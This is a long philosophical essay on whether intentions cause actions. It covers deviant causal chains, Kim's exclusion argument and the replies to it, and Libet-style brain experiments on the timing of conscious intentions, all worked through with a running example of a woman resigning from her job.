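The gunman's case is easier. He planned to kill his enemy with the bullet, and his plan did not include the pigs. So perhaps an intentional killing must follow the killer's plan. Keil objects that events never follow a plan exactly, and plans leave out most of the details. If the bullet had killed the enemy by hitting his shoulder instead of his chest, few people would excuse the gunman. The theory therefore needs a limit on how much deviation is allowed. Requiring a match with the plan also does little to resolve the climber's case, since his plan may have been only to loosen his hold.

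To handle cases like the climber's, Alfred Mele proposed that the intention must be the proximate cause of the action, with nothing in between. In the climber's case, nervousness came in between. But something always comes between an intention and the movement of a hand. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes an objection based on muscle contractions, which cause the movement and may themselves count as things the agent does. If they do, ordinary movements fail Mele's test. Some philosophers answer that an action begins earlier, when the person starts trying to move, and that the visible movement is only a result. The climber never started trying, so on this view he correctly counts as not having acted, but the view itself is disputed.

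A more promising repair requires the intention to keep shaping the movement while it happens. A man letting go on purpose would open his hand wider if the rope stuck to it, and would undo a safety latch if he noticed one holding the rope to his hips. Nervousness that loosened his grip would not produce these adjustments. When Ana hands over the letter, her arm follows the manager's hand if the hand moves. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith have all defended conditions of this kind.

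This explains what is missing in the climber, but it may not be enough. Suppose Ana's arm is paralysed, and a neuroscientist who can read her intentions stimulates her muscles so that the arm does exactly what she intends, adjusting it whenever she would have. The movement is fully sensitive to her intention, yet people may disagree about whether she is the one moving it.

Alvin Goldman thought philosophers could leave the details to neurophysiologists, who would discover how wants and beliefs normally lead to action. Keil replies that there is no distinction in nature between normal and deviant causal chains. He compares deviant chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them. A physiologist could describe everything that happened in the climber's body without finding any violation of a law of nature.

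Davidson "despair[ed] of spelling out" the right way for mental states to cause an action. Spelling it out would require a strict law that a person acts whenever certain mental conditions hold, and he didn't believe in such laws. Keil defends this pessimism. In his notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* (2004), Speaks asks whether it leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. It does leave him without a definition of intentional action, but the claim that intentions cause actions doesn't need one. We can know that a rock broke a window without being able to list every sequence of events that would count as a rock breaking a window.

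### Guidance and purpose

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action because the person guides it while it is going on, not because of what happened before it. He imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he does nothing, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready to step in and could do so effectively. Frankfurt thought that a spider crossing a table also guides its legs, though few people would say that spiders deliberate.

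In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci argues that the climber and the pigs puzzle people because control is missing in both cases. If control is necessary for action, he says, earlier mental causes can't be enough. He denies that a movement must have a particular mental cause to be an action, though he doesn't deny that intentions play a part in action or that they may sometimes be causes.

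This is a fair criticism of theories that explain an action only by what came before it. But guidance needs an aim, and the driver's readiness to turn the wheel counts as guidance only because he is trying to get somewhere. *Die Natur der menschlichen Handlung in Bezug auf Frankfurts Handlungstheorie* argues on similar grounds that an account of action must include both the reasons that start it and the aim that directs it. Ana's intention could plausibly both start her action and direct it. Many causal theorists have therefore adopted Frankfurt's idea and say that an intention must guide the movement as well as start it. Mele argues that control itself requires mental causes, which Di Nucci disputes.

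Other philosophers have tried to answer Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. George Wilson and Scott Sehon think that an action's purpose determines its reason, and that purposes don't reduce to causes. Suppose Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had tasted bland, but not if it had been unhealthy. So she ate it for her health, and we can explain this without mentioning a cause. But on several theories of causation, facts about what would have happened otherwise are what make something a cause. Capraru asks why such facts hold if reasons cause nothing. Wilson answered that this is a fundamental fact about agency, but that doesn't explain much.

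Davidson was too quick to assume that only causation could meet his challenge. Ginet's account, on which a person acts for the reason she intends her action to satisfy, also meets it. Ginet denied that reasons cause free actions, but was willing to accept that they cause other actions. Capraru makes a better case for causation, based on how regularly people act on their reasons. Causation also explains how an intention can steer a movement to its end.

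### Intentional but not free

If Ana's intention caused her action in the right way, she handed over the letter intentionally, but not necessarily freely. Frankfurt's unwilling addict may intend to take the drug, and that intention may guide his every movement as he fetches it and measures out the dose. He acts intentionally, but on a craving he hates and can't resist. The causal theory also leaves open where an intention came from. Ana's could result from a week's thought, a manipulator's scheme or a chain of events that began before she was born.

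In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson considered the proposal that Ana can stay if she would stay intentionally given wants and beliefs that favoured staying. This improves on "she would have stayed if she had chosen to", because coming to have a want is not something she does. Choosing can be an act, so we can ask whether she was able to do it. Chisholm thought the problem remained, because she might have been unable to have the want. Davidson replied that this inability doesn't matter to freedom in the basic sense.

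Davidson gave up the proposal as a definition because the climber example shows that a want can cause the right movement in the wrong way. He still believed that freedom to act is a causal power and that determinism does not threaten it. He wrote that he knew of no argument to the contrary that was "more than superficially plausible". He wrote this two years before van Inwagen first published the consequence argument.

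## If the brain causes the movement, does the intention still cause the action?

When Ana holds out the letter, her arm moves because nerves signal her muscles to contract. A physiologist could trace the movement back through her neurons without mentioning that she intended to resign, so her intention seems to play no part in causing it. Similarly, the neuroscientist Sam Harris said of his choice of coffee over tea, "The choice was made for me by events in my brain".

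The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into the exclusion argument, which Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) count among the most prominent objections to the idea that mental states cause anything. Kim aimed it at non-reductive physicalism, a popular view on which mental states depend entirely on physical states but are not identical to them. In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2017) restated Kim's argument as one against free will and tried to refute it.

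### The exclusion argument

Applied to Ana, the argument has four premises:

1. Ana resigned freely only if her mental states, such as her intention, caused her to.
2. If anything caused her action, then some physical state at the same time was sufficient for it.
3. Her mental states are not identical to physical states, but they depend on them, so that her mind could not have been different unless something physical had been different too.
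4. If a physical state is sufficient for an event, nothing else at that time causes the event, except in cases of genuine double causation. (Philosophers call this the exclusion principle.)

Suppose Ana resigned freely. Then her intention caused her to hand in the letter, and some physical state at that time, presumably the brain state on which the intention depended, was sufficient for her doing so. Her intention is not identical to that state, so by the exclusion principle it did not cause her action. This contradicts the supposition, so she did not resign freely. The same reasoning applies to every action.

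The exception in the fourth premise covers cases like two assassins shooting the same man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Such coincidences are rare, and it would be very strange if one occurred every time a person acted. Ana's case also differs because she could not have been in that brain state without having the intention, whereas either assassin could have fired without the other.

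### Why chance doesn't help

The exclusion argument doesn't rely on determinism or on facts about the distant past. Suppose a chance event in Ana's brain on Friday morning gave her the courage to go through with her plan. The state of her brain as she stood at the desk would still have been sufficient for what she did next, and her intention would still seem to play no part in causing it. Libertarians therefore have to answer the argument too, since most of them want Ana's own reasons to cause her action.

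Chance might also enter between the brain state and the movement, so that no physical state was strictly sufficient for her action. The second premise would then be false if undetermined actions can have causes, as most libertarians believe. But List and Menzies show that the argument can do without sufficiency. Let I be Ana's intention, B the brain state on which it depends, and R her handing in the letter. Suppose the intention makes the action 95 per cent likely, so that P(R | I) = 0.95. Since she can't be in state B without having the intention,

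P(R | B) = P(R | B and I).

If the details of her brain state make no further difference once she has the intention, then

P(R | B and I) = P(R | I) = 0.95.

So the brain state makes the action exactly as likely as the intention does. Anyone who thinks an intention plays no causal role when a physical state is sufficient for the action will probably think the same when a physical state makes the action 95 per cent likely.

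### Is the intention just a brain state?

Some philosophers reject one of the first two premises. An agent causalist can say that Ana herself, rather than any of her mental states, caused her action. A dualist who believes that a non-physical mind moves the body can deny that the action had a sufficient physical cause. Both replies require many metaphysical assumptions, and there is strong evidence that events with causes have sufficient physical conditions.

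Kim rejected the third premise. As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) explains, he did not doubt that mental states cause things, and he concluded that non-reductive physicalism must be wrong. If Ana's intention is a state of her brain, the two cannot compete as causes. But according to *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory*, Kim himself worried that reducing mental causes to physical ones looked like "a form of mental irrealism".

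The usual objection to the identity reply is that many different physical states can realise the same mental state. List and Menzies's *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* illustrates this with an experiment on monkeys by Richard Andersen and his colleagues. The researchers recorded from single neurons in a region that encodes plans to reach for things. From the neurons' average firing rates, a program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Very different sequences of firing can produce the same average rate, so the same intention can occur with many different firing patterns. It can't be identical to all of them, since they differ from one another.

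This shows that Ana's intention isn't identical to one exact pattern of firing, but it could still be identical to something coarser in her brain, such as an average firing rate.

List and Menzies add that people can rationally control their intentions but not their brain states, because they are seldom aware of their brain states. This is less convincing, because someone who fills a glass with water fills it with H₂O even if she doesn't know that water is H₂O.

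### The pigeon and the crimson target

Most of the recent debate concerns the exclusion principle. In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck at all red things and at nothing else. She sees a crimson target and pecks. Being crimson is sufficient for being red, and in these circumstances it is also sufficient to make her peck. By the exclusion principle, the target's redness therefore does not cause the peck. Yet the redness seems to be what makes her peck, and "because it was crimson" wrongly suggests that she would have ignored a scarlet target. Yablo concluded that a cause must be proportional to its effect, meaning that it includes enough detail to bring about the effect and no more.

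List and Menzies use a medical example to show that a description of a cause can be too specific or not specific enough. A drug cures an illness at any regular dose of 150 milligrams or more, and a patient who takes exactly 150 recovers. Describing the cause as a dose of more than 50 milligrams is not specific enough, because patients who take 100 stay ill. Describing it as a dose of exactly 150 is too specific, because patients who take 200 also recover. The cause was a dose of at least 150.

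List and Menzies capture this idea by treating a cause as something that makes a difference. On their account, C causes E if and only if two conditionals are true:

- If C were present, E would occur.
- If C were absent, E would not occur.

### Three brain states and one intention

Suppose Ana's brain could be in any of five states as she stands at the desk on Friday. In states 1, 2 and 3 she intends to hand in the letter, and each of these states is sufficient for her to do so. In state 4 she has decided to wait until Monday, and in state 5 to keep her job. Her brain is actually in state 1. States 2 and 3 differ from it only in when a few neurons fire, so if her brain had not been in state 1, it would have been in state 2 or 3.

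| Candidate cause | If it were present, would she hand in the letter? | If it were absent, would she keep the letter? | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her intention to hand it in | Yes | Yes, because she would be in state 4 or 5 | Yes |
| State 1 | Yes | No, because she would be in state 2 or 3 | No |
| State 1 or 2 | Yes | No, because she would be in state 3 | No |
| State 1, 2 or 3 | Yes | Yes, because she would be in state 4 or 5 | Yes |

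Ana's intention caused her action, while State 1 was sufficient for the action but did not cause it. If this is right, the exclusion principle is false, because an action can have a mental cause even when a separate physical state is sufficient for it. List and Menzies go further and argue that in cases like this the mental cause excludes the exact brain state from being a cause.

The test doesn't always favour the mind. Suppose an electrode on Ana's scalp records a trace of a particular shape, and only state 1 produces that shape. If she had been in state 2 or 3, she would have had the same intention but the trace would have looked different. State 1 therefore caused the trace, and her intention did not. (To get this result, List and Menzies have to depart slightly from Lewis's theory of "would" conditionals. On that theory, "if she had the intention, the trace would have this shape" is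 automatically true when both parts are true. They count situations very similar to the actual one as well.)

In the last row of the table, "State 1, 2 or 3" describes Ana's brain and passes the test, which is a problem for any account that leaves the brain out. If the three states share some neural feature, such as an average firing rate, that feature made the difference too. This doesn't help a sceptic about free will, because the shared feature is present exactly when the intention is. If the feature is the intention, then her intention caused her action. If it isn't, the sceptic still has to explain why the feature counts as the cause and the intention doesn't, when Ana would have kept the letter without either.

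### Woodward's interventions

The philosopher James Woodward treats causes as things that somebody could in principle use to change an effect. To find out whether X causes Y, we imagine an intervention, a change to X from outside that affects Y only through X. Randomly assigning a drug to patients in a trial is a real example. If Ana's manager had offered her on Thursday the independent work she wanted, and the offer had changed her mind, she would have kept the letter, so her intention made a difference to what she did.

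Experimenters normally hold other possible causes fixed when they intervene. Critics have asked what happens if we hold Ana's brain state fixed and change only her intention. She can't lose the intention while her brain stays exactly the same, so one might conclude that by Woodward's own standard her intention causes nothing. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments are mistaken about what it is appropriate to hold fixed. This seems right, because we wouldn't test whether redness matters to Sophie by trying to remove the red from a target while keeping it crimson.

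Woodward rejects List and Menzies' claim that causes must be proportional. On interventionist theories of causation, a state of a thing causes an effect if at least one alternative to that state would have changed the effect. Of the four alternatives to state 1, Ana would still have handed in the letter in states 2 and 3, but not in 4 or 5. So state 1 and her intention were both causes of her action. *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* traces the disagreement partly to different assumptions about what makes "would" conditionals true.

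Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* defends the weaker requirement with the example of a house plant that lives if it gets a moderate amount of water but dies if it gets none or too much. If nobody waters it and it dies, the lack of water killed it, even though flooding it would have killed it too. List and Menzies's test, extended to cases with several alternatives, has trouble with this result. Weslake thinks "Sophie pecked because the target was crimson" is true but a poor explanation, because it gives less information about when she would peck. In the same way, it would be true but unhelpful to say that Ana resigned because her brain was in state 1.

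### When the exact brain state passes

The table relied on the assumption that if Ana's brain had not been in state 1, it would have been in state 2 or 3. Woodward sees no reason to assume that another realiser would have occurred unless some backup mechanism guarantees it. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger (2021) describes a case where the corresponding assumption fails. Scientists put a crimson disc and a blue disc in a box and draw one at random. They draw the crimson one, and Sophie pecks. If the disc had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. Its being crimson therefore passes List and Menzies's test, though the shade mattered no more to her than before.

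Ana could be in the same position. Perhaps her brain would have been in state 4 if it had not been in state 1. Then she would have kept the letter without state 1, so state 1 passes both parts of the test. Her intention still passes too, so this doesn't show that she didn't act on it. But it does show that List and Menzies's stronger claim, that the intention excludes the brain state, depends on facts about Ana's brain that seem irrelevant.

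Jäger, adapting Yablo, also asks whether each candidate was needed for the effect. If the disc had been red without being crimson, Sophie would still have pecked, so it didn't need to be crimson. If Ana had had the intention without state 1, she would still have handed in the letter, so state 1 wasn't needed either. On this account her intention was a cause and state 1 was not, whatever the alternatives were. The exclusion principle, stated for difference-making causes, is then true, but it rules out the brain state instead of the intention.

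Theories that require causes to be proportional to their effects have a further problem. In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell points out that ordinary causal claims rarely meet this requirement. Socrates died from drinking hemlock, but another poison would also have killed him, so the requirement implies that the hemlock was not the cause. Similarly, if Suzy throws a rock through a window while Billy stands ready to throw it if she doesn't, Suzy breaks the window even though it would have broken without her throw. If Billy's readiness doesn't stop Suzy's throw from being a cause, it is hard to see why the availability of states 2 and 3 should stop state 1 from being one. McDonnell concludes that proportionality makes for good explanations but is no use against the exclusion argument.

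That conclusion affects Yablo, Jäger, and List and Menzies more than Woodward. A defender of free will doesn't need to rule out the brain state as a cause, because the first premise requires only that Ana's intention was a cause, and on Woodward's weaker test it was.

### Pushing and making a difference

Kim had a more basic objection. He thought that mental causation requires "generation, or effective production and determination", and that something could make a difference without producing anything. One billiard ball, for example, produces another's movement by hitting it. A critic may say that if Ana's neurons alone produce her movement, the fact that she would have kept the letter without the intention hardly shows that the intention caused her action. A barometer falls before a storm, and if it hadn't fallen there would probably have been no storm, but the fall doesn't cause the storm.

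The barometer is a poor comparison, because pushing its needle up would not prevent the storm, whereas talking Ana out of her intention would prevent the resignation. List and Menzies add that the idea of production is obscure. Kim took it from Anscombe, who treated it as basic and did not define it. It can't just mean being sufficient for an effect. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient, in the circumstances, for his not becoming pregnant, but the pill is not the reason he doesn't. Scientists use controlled experiments to find out what makes a difference. If causation were something more, they would need a separate reason to believe they had found any.

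Causation by absence is also hard to explain as production. Neglect can kill a plant, though nothing passes from the missing water to its leaves. Still, these problems don't prove that production doesn't exist, or that people don't care about it when they ask whether an action was really theirs.

A sceptic who relies on production also has to say at what level it happens. Neurons depend on molecules much as intentions depend on neurons. If depending on an underlying physical state always deprives a thing of causal power, only the smallest particles produce anything. Then Ana's brain didn't make her resign either, and air pressure doesn't cause wind. The sceptic could answer that a brain state is an arrangement of particles, so it keeps its causal power. But Kim's opponents can ask why the same can't be said of an intention.

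To defeat free will with the exclusion argument, a sceptic would have to explain what production is, show that brain states have it and intentions lack it, and show that acting freely requires it. Nobody has yet done all of this. Defenders of free will who rely on difference-making have less to prove, but they still have to show that, as a matter of fact, people's actions follow their intentions when the intentions change and other things stay the same. In everyday life this is usually easy to check. List observes that giving people information or a new motive is usually a better way to change what they do than trying to alter their brains directly.

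But what is true of the plan Ana made on Sunday may not be true of her conscious intention to hold out the letter now. If that intention formed only after her brain had started the movement, she would have held out the letter without it.

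## Do brain experiments show that conscious intentions come too late?

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke asked people to move whenever they liked and recorded their brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. They found a slow build-up of negative voltage, now known as the readiness potential, that began a second or so before each movement. It is hard to see in a single recording, so researchers line up dozens of recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

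The American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet wondered whether people also feel the urge to move that early. If they don't, the brain may start a movement, such as Ana holding out the letter, before the person consciously intends it.

### Libet's clock

*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) reports an experiment with six students, five of whom gave usable data. Each student watched a spot of light travel round a clock face once every 2.56 seconds. After the spot's first turn, she flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. Libet told the students to let the urge come by itself, without planning when to act. After each movement, the student said where the spot had been when she first felt the urge. Each series had 40 movements, and the researchers averaged the 40 recordings.

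The students reported the urge about 200 milliseconds, a fifth of a second, before their muscles became active. The readiness potential began earlier:

- In series where students remembered planning some of the movements a little ahead, it began about 1,025 milliseconds before the muscles became active. Libet called these potentials type I.
- In series where all 40 movements felt spontaneous, it usually began about 535 milliseconds before. Libet called these type II.

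Even when the students remembered no planning, the readiness potential typically began about a third of a second before the reported urge. Libet also tested how accurately they could use the clock by giving them faint pulses on the hand at unpredictable times. On average, they placed the pulses 47 milliseconds too early. Correcting for that error moves the urge to about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which widens the gap.

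Libet concluded that the brain begins even a spontaneous voluntary act unconsciously. In his view, the brain "decides" to begin the act, or at least gets ready to begin it, before the person knows about it. But if the brain is only preparing to act at that point, the decision may not have happened yet.

He thought a person could still consciously veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds, and his students reported urges that they had felt and then suppressed. He also wrote that his results did not exclude conscious control of actions that people deliberate about first, as Ana did for a week.

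Others have gone further, and they often run together three claims:

- Decisions are unconscious: the brain settles what a person will do before she is aware of it.
- Conscious intentions are idle: they have no effect on what she does.
- Nobody has free will.

None of these claims follows from another without further argument. A decision might begin unconsciously and still give rise to a conscious intention that guides the movement. A person's intentions might also cause her actions even though she lacks free will, as when Frankfurt's unwilling addict measures out his dose.

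### Reading a choice from the brain

Libet's students chose only when to move. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues reported an experiment in which people also chose what to do (*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*). They lay in a scanner that tracks changes in blood oxygen and watched a screen that showed a new letter every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. They usually reported deciding no more than a second before the press.

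The researchers trained a program to tell left choices from right ones by the pattern of activity in small patches of the brain, then tested it on recordings it had not seen. The analysis covered 12 people. Patterns in two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one in the parietal cortex, towards the back, held some information about the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Because blood flow lags behind the activity of neurons, the researchers estimated that the information was present up to 10 seconds before the decision.

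Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, recorded from inside the brains of twelve people with severe epilepsy, who had electrodes implanted so that doctors could find where their seizures began. The patients did Libet's task with a key press while the researchers recorded from 1,019 units, each a single neuron or a small cluster of neurons. In the medial frontal lobe, which includes areas involved in preparing movements, 17 per cent of units changed their firing rate before the reported urge, compared with 8 per cent in the temporal lobe. The researchers then tested whether a program could detect the change.

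| Experiment | What the program had to tell apart | Time before the reported decision or urge | Accuracy | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and colleagues | Left or right button | Up to 10 seconds | About 60% | 50% |
| Soon and colleagues | Which of six time windows the activity came from | About 5 seconds | About 20% | 17% |
| Fried and colleagues, 512 units | Current activity or earlier activity | 1 second | Over 70% | 50% |
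| Fried and colleagues, 256 units | Current activity or earlier activity | 0.7 seconds | Over 80% | 50% |
| Fried and colleagues, 512 units | Current activity or earlier activity | 0.5 seconds | Nearly 90% | 50% |

The accuracies for Soon's experiment come from Maoz, Mudrik and colleagues (2014), in *On Reporting the Onset of the Intention to Move*.

The high figures in the table come from an easy test. Fried's program had to distinguish activity shortly before the urge from activity in a baseline period 1.5 to 2.5 seconds before the urge. All the recordings ended in a movement, so the program was never tested on similar activity that led to no movement. The researchers also reached these figures by pooling neurons from different patients as if they belonged to one brain. In three patients who could choose which hand to use, the program also predicted the choice better than chance.

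Predicting which button a person would press was harder, and Soon's program got only about 60 presses in 100 right, where guessing would get 50. This may be because the brain had already settled the choice but the scanner read it badly, or because the early activity only made one button more likely. If the activity made one button 60 per cent likely, even a perfect reading of it would be right only 60 per cent of the time.

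Maoz and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their experiments, monkeys chose between a small early reward and a larger later one. Activity in single neurons partly predicted the choice before the monkeys had learned how long the delays would be, and it predicted best when the two options were nearly equal in value. Soon's participants had no reason to prefer either button, so a slight bias could easily have swung the choice.

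The basic finding seems to be real. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and again found early information at the front of the brain. Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019), in *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, let people choose which of two pictures to imagine, and could partly predict the choice up to 11 seconds ahead. But John-Dylan Haynes, who led Soon's project, cautioned in a press release carried by the German science news service idw that "we do not know yet where the final decision is made". He said it was also unknown whether a person can still reverse a decision these regions have prepared.

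### A slow ramp made of noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argued that the readiness potential may mostly be random fluctuation, which looks like a plan taking shape because of how researchers average it.

Their model is a standard one for decisions based on evidence. When someone tries to make out a figure in fog, evidence for one answer builds up in the brain until it reaches a threshold, and the person responds. In Libet's task there is no evidence about when to move, so in this model the brain mostly accumulates its own background noise. Let x be the level of activity in the areas that prepare the movement. In each short time step Δt, it changes by

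Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- I is a constant push towards moving. It comes from the instructions, since the participant knows that she should move at some point.
- k is the leak. The higher the activity, the faster it drains away, so the push alone would bring x to the level I/k and hold it there.
- ξ is a random number drawn afresh at each step, and c sets how large the random changes are.

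The person moves shortly after x first reaches a threshold. If I is 0.11, k is 0.5 per second and c is 0.1, x hovers around 0.22 and typically deviates from that level by c/√(2k), or 0.1. If the threshold is 0.3, the push alone never raises x that far, but with the noise added, x will eventually reach it.

Because activity drains away only gradually, it is usually high for a while before it reaches a peak. Suppose we pick out all the moments when it stands at some high level b. Its average level s seconds earlier was

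m + (b − m)e^(−ks),

where m is the usual level I/k. With k at 0.5, the average one second before the peak is already 61 per cent of the way from the usual level to b, and two seconds before it is 37 per cent of the way. Plotted forwards in time, this is a smooth curve that climbs faster and faster, like a readiness potential. (Picking out only the first crossings of a threshold, as the model requires, makes the last part steeper.)

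The same thing would happen with a river that rises and falls at random. If we averaged its level over the weeks before every flood, the average would climb steadily towards the flood, even though nothing a week earlier had settled that there would be one. In other weeks the river would have risen just as high and then fallen. In Libet's experiment, the rises in brain activity that fell back never entered the average, because there was no movement to line them up with.

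Libet anticipated a similar objection. He accepted that activity might have to reach a threshold before the brain "decides", but he thought something would still have to trigger the rise in activity when the readiness potential began. In Schurger's model, no trigger is needed because the fluctuations go on all the time. The decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when people report the urge.

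Schurger and colleagues tested the model in two ways. They chose its settings to match how long 16 participants waited before moving, and the same settings then closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They also interrupted people at random with a click that meant "move at once". If activity drifts up and down all the time, people should react fastest when the click comes while activity is near the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow a slow build-up that had begun well before the click, even though nobody could have anticipated when the click would come. The researchers added that they had shown only that the potential could be noise, not that it is.

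Other evidence counts against reading the potential as a decision. Maoz and colleagues describe work by Judy Trevena and Jeff Miller, who found no significant difference between the potentials before decisions to move and those before decisions not to move. In another experiment, people looking through photographs of nature pressed a button to see the next picture on some trials, while on others it appeared by itself after a similar wait. The average recording showed the usual early ramp before a press, but a program that had to tell the two kinds of trial apart did little better than chance until about a tenth of a second before the press. When the researchers used the older method, comparing activity just before a press with activity earlier in the same trial, the program seemed to succeed much sooner. The same happened with simulated data that contained no signal, which casts doubt on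 the early successes in Fried's experiment.

Noise may not fully explain the brain activity that precedes a voluntary movement. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found that brain activity became more consistent from trial to trial before movements people chose to make than before movements they were told to make. That suggests some consistent process of preparation. The accumulator model can fit this result, but only with the added assumption that the noise shrinks before the person acts.

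Still, the model removes the best reason for dating the decision half a second before the movement. If the ramp comes from averaging, its "onset" need not be an event in the brain, and it makes little sense to ask whether the urge came before or after it. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021) draw this conclusion in *What is the readiness potential?*. But the model doesn't show that the conscious urge helps to cause the movement, and they leave open whether it does or only accompanies it.

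### Can people time their own urges?

Libet's argument also depends on the reported time of the urge. His own data give some reason to doubt such reports, because the students placed the start of their movements 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active. He thought they might have sensed the brain's command rather than the movement. In three series, students also reported that a few movements had surprised them because they had felt no urge beforehand.

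Later experiments suggest that people partly work out afterwards when they decided. William Banks and Eve Isham (2009) played a tone just after people pressed a button, varying the delay by a few hundredths of a second. The later the tone came, the later people said they had decided, though the tone couldn't have affected a decision they had already carried out. Having to watch a clock also affects the readiness potential. According to Maoz and colleagues, Miller and others found that it was much smaller in people who pressed a key without watching one.

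If the process behind the readiness potential caused the urge to move, the urge should come earlier when the potential does. Patrick Haggard and Martin Eimer tested this in 1999 and found no such relationship. They did find one for a related signal that begins later and differs between left and right movements, but a larger study failed to confirm it.

A 2021 meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments by Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese found broadly the same order of events that Libet had reported. But its estimate of the gap between the start of the brain activity and the conscious intention came from only six studies and was very uncertain.

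Alfred Mele accepts the reported times for the sake of argument but questions whether the brain activity half a second before the movement was an intention. People who have agreed to press a button at a signal usually respond in under a quarter of a second. If the signal produces an intention to press now, such an intention needs only about that long to produce a movement. The brain activity that began 535 milliseconds before Libet's students moved was therefore too early to be one. Mele thinks it was more likely a step towards an intention, which would put the intention itself near the reported urge.

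### Choices that matter

Flexing a wrist for no reason is an odd model for a decision like Ana's. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared choices made with and without a reason. They showed 18 people the names of two charities at a time. In the deliberate trials, participants chose which charity they wanted to give 1,000 dollars to. In the arbitrary trials, both charities received 500 dollars whichever key they pressed. People saw the same sort of screen and pressed the same keys in both kinds of trial, which differed only in whether they had a reason for choosing.

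The participants treated the two tasks differently. They took an average of 2.3 seconds over the deliberate choices and 1 second over the arbitrary ones. Their deliberate choices agreed with their earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, and their arbitrary choices 52 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50.

A readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no significant one before the deliberate choices. Schurger's model would predict this, since people who care about the outcome can decide based on reasons rather than noise. The result also means that findings about arbitrary movements may not apply to decisions people have reasons for.

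The evidence that there was no potential at all before deliberate choices is weaker than the evidence that deliberate and arbitrary choices differed. The researchers' first analysis of whether it was absent was inconclusive. When they measured the voltage against a period closer to the movement, the data were about three times as probable if there was no potential as if there was one, which counts as moderate support. Five of the 18 people showed a significant downward slope in voltage before their deliberate choices, compared with 14 before their arbitrary ones. The difference in decision time could also have contributed to the contrast, though the contrast remained when the researchers compared the faster deliberate choosers with the slower arbitrary ones. Even if the potential was absent, that wouldn't show that the deliberate choices were conscious from start to finish, because other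 unconscious processes could have shaped them without producing a signal at the top of the scalp.

Choosing between two charities in two seconds is still very different from spending a week thinking about a job. Seghezzi, Yon and Haggard (2025), in *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, point out that researchers have tended to study either how people carry out long sequences of steps or how they generate an action of their own accord. People solving a real problem usually have to do both.

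### The last moment to stop

If the readiness potential marked a settled decision, people should be unable to cancel a movement once the potential had begun. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2016). Participants tried to press a foot pedal while a light was green. A computer monitored their brain activity and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. Participants lost points if they pressed after that, so they had a reason to stop.

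Participants could often cancel the movement even after the readiness potential had begun. If the red light came less than about 200 milliseconds before the movement, they at least began to move. So the early part of the potential doesn't commit a person to moving.

This supports only part of Libet's idea of a veto. The participants stopped because a light told them to, and the 200 milliseconds include the time they needed to see it and react. The experiment doesn't show that someone can call off a movement without a signal between feeling the urge and acting on it, or that such a veto would begin consciously. If unconscious activity prepares the urge to move, it might also prepare the decision not to. Libet's students remembered suppressing some of their urges, but we can't tell from their memories what led up to the suppression.

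### Plans made in advance

Libet's students had also made a conscious decision long before any readiness potential, when they agreed to flex their wrists when they felt like it. Schurger and colleagues suggest that people carry out this sort of agreement by bringing the activity that prepares the movement closer to its threshold and letting a chance fluctuation push it over. The conscious plan would then help explain why the students moved at all, and the chance fluctuation would explain why they moved at one moment and not half a second later.

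Mele's evidence that conscious plans affect action comes from research on implementation intentions, which are plans that specify when, where and how a person will do something, often in the form "if I am in situation S, I will do A". In a study by Sarah Milne, Sheina Orbell and Paschal Sheeran, 91 per cent of the students who learned about the benefits of vigorous exercise and wrote down when and where they would exercise in the following week did so. In the groups that made no such plan, fewer than 40 per cent exercised. The researchers had assigned students to the groups at random, so the plan seems to have made the difference.

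Few studies find effects that large. A common measure is d, the difference between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread within a group. Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found a d of 0.65, which means that the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. In 2024 Sheeran, Olivia Listrom and Gollwitzer analysed 642 tests and found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Simple prompts in everyday life can have much smaller effects. In a 2011 field experiment by Katherine Milkman and colleagues, about 33 per cent of employees who received an ordinary reminder about a free flu vaccination got it. A reminder with space to write down a date and time raised this by about 4 percentage points.

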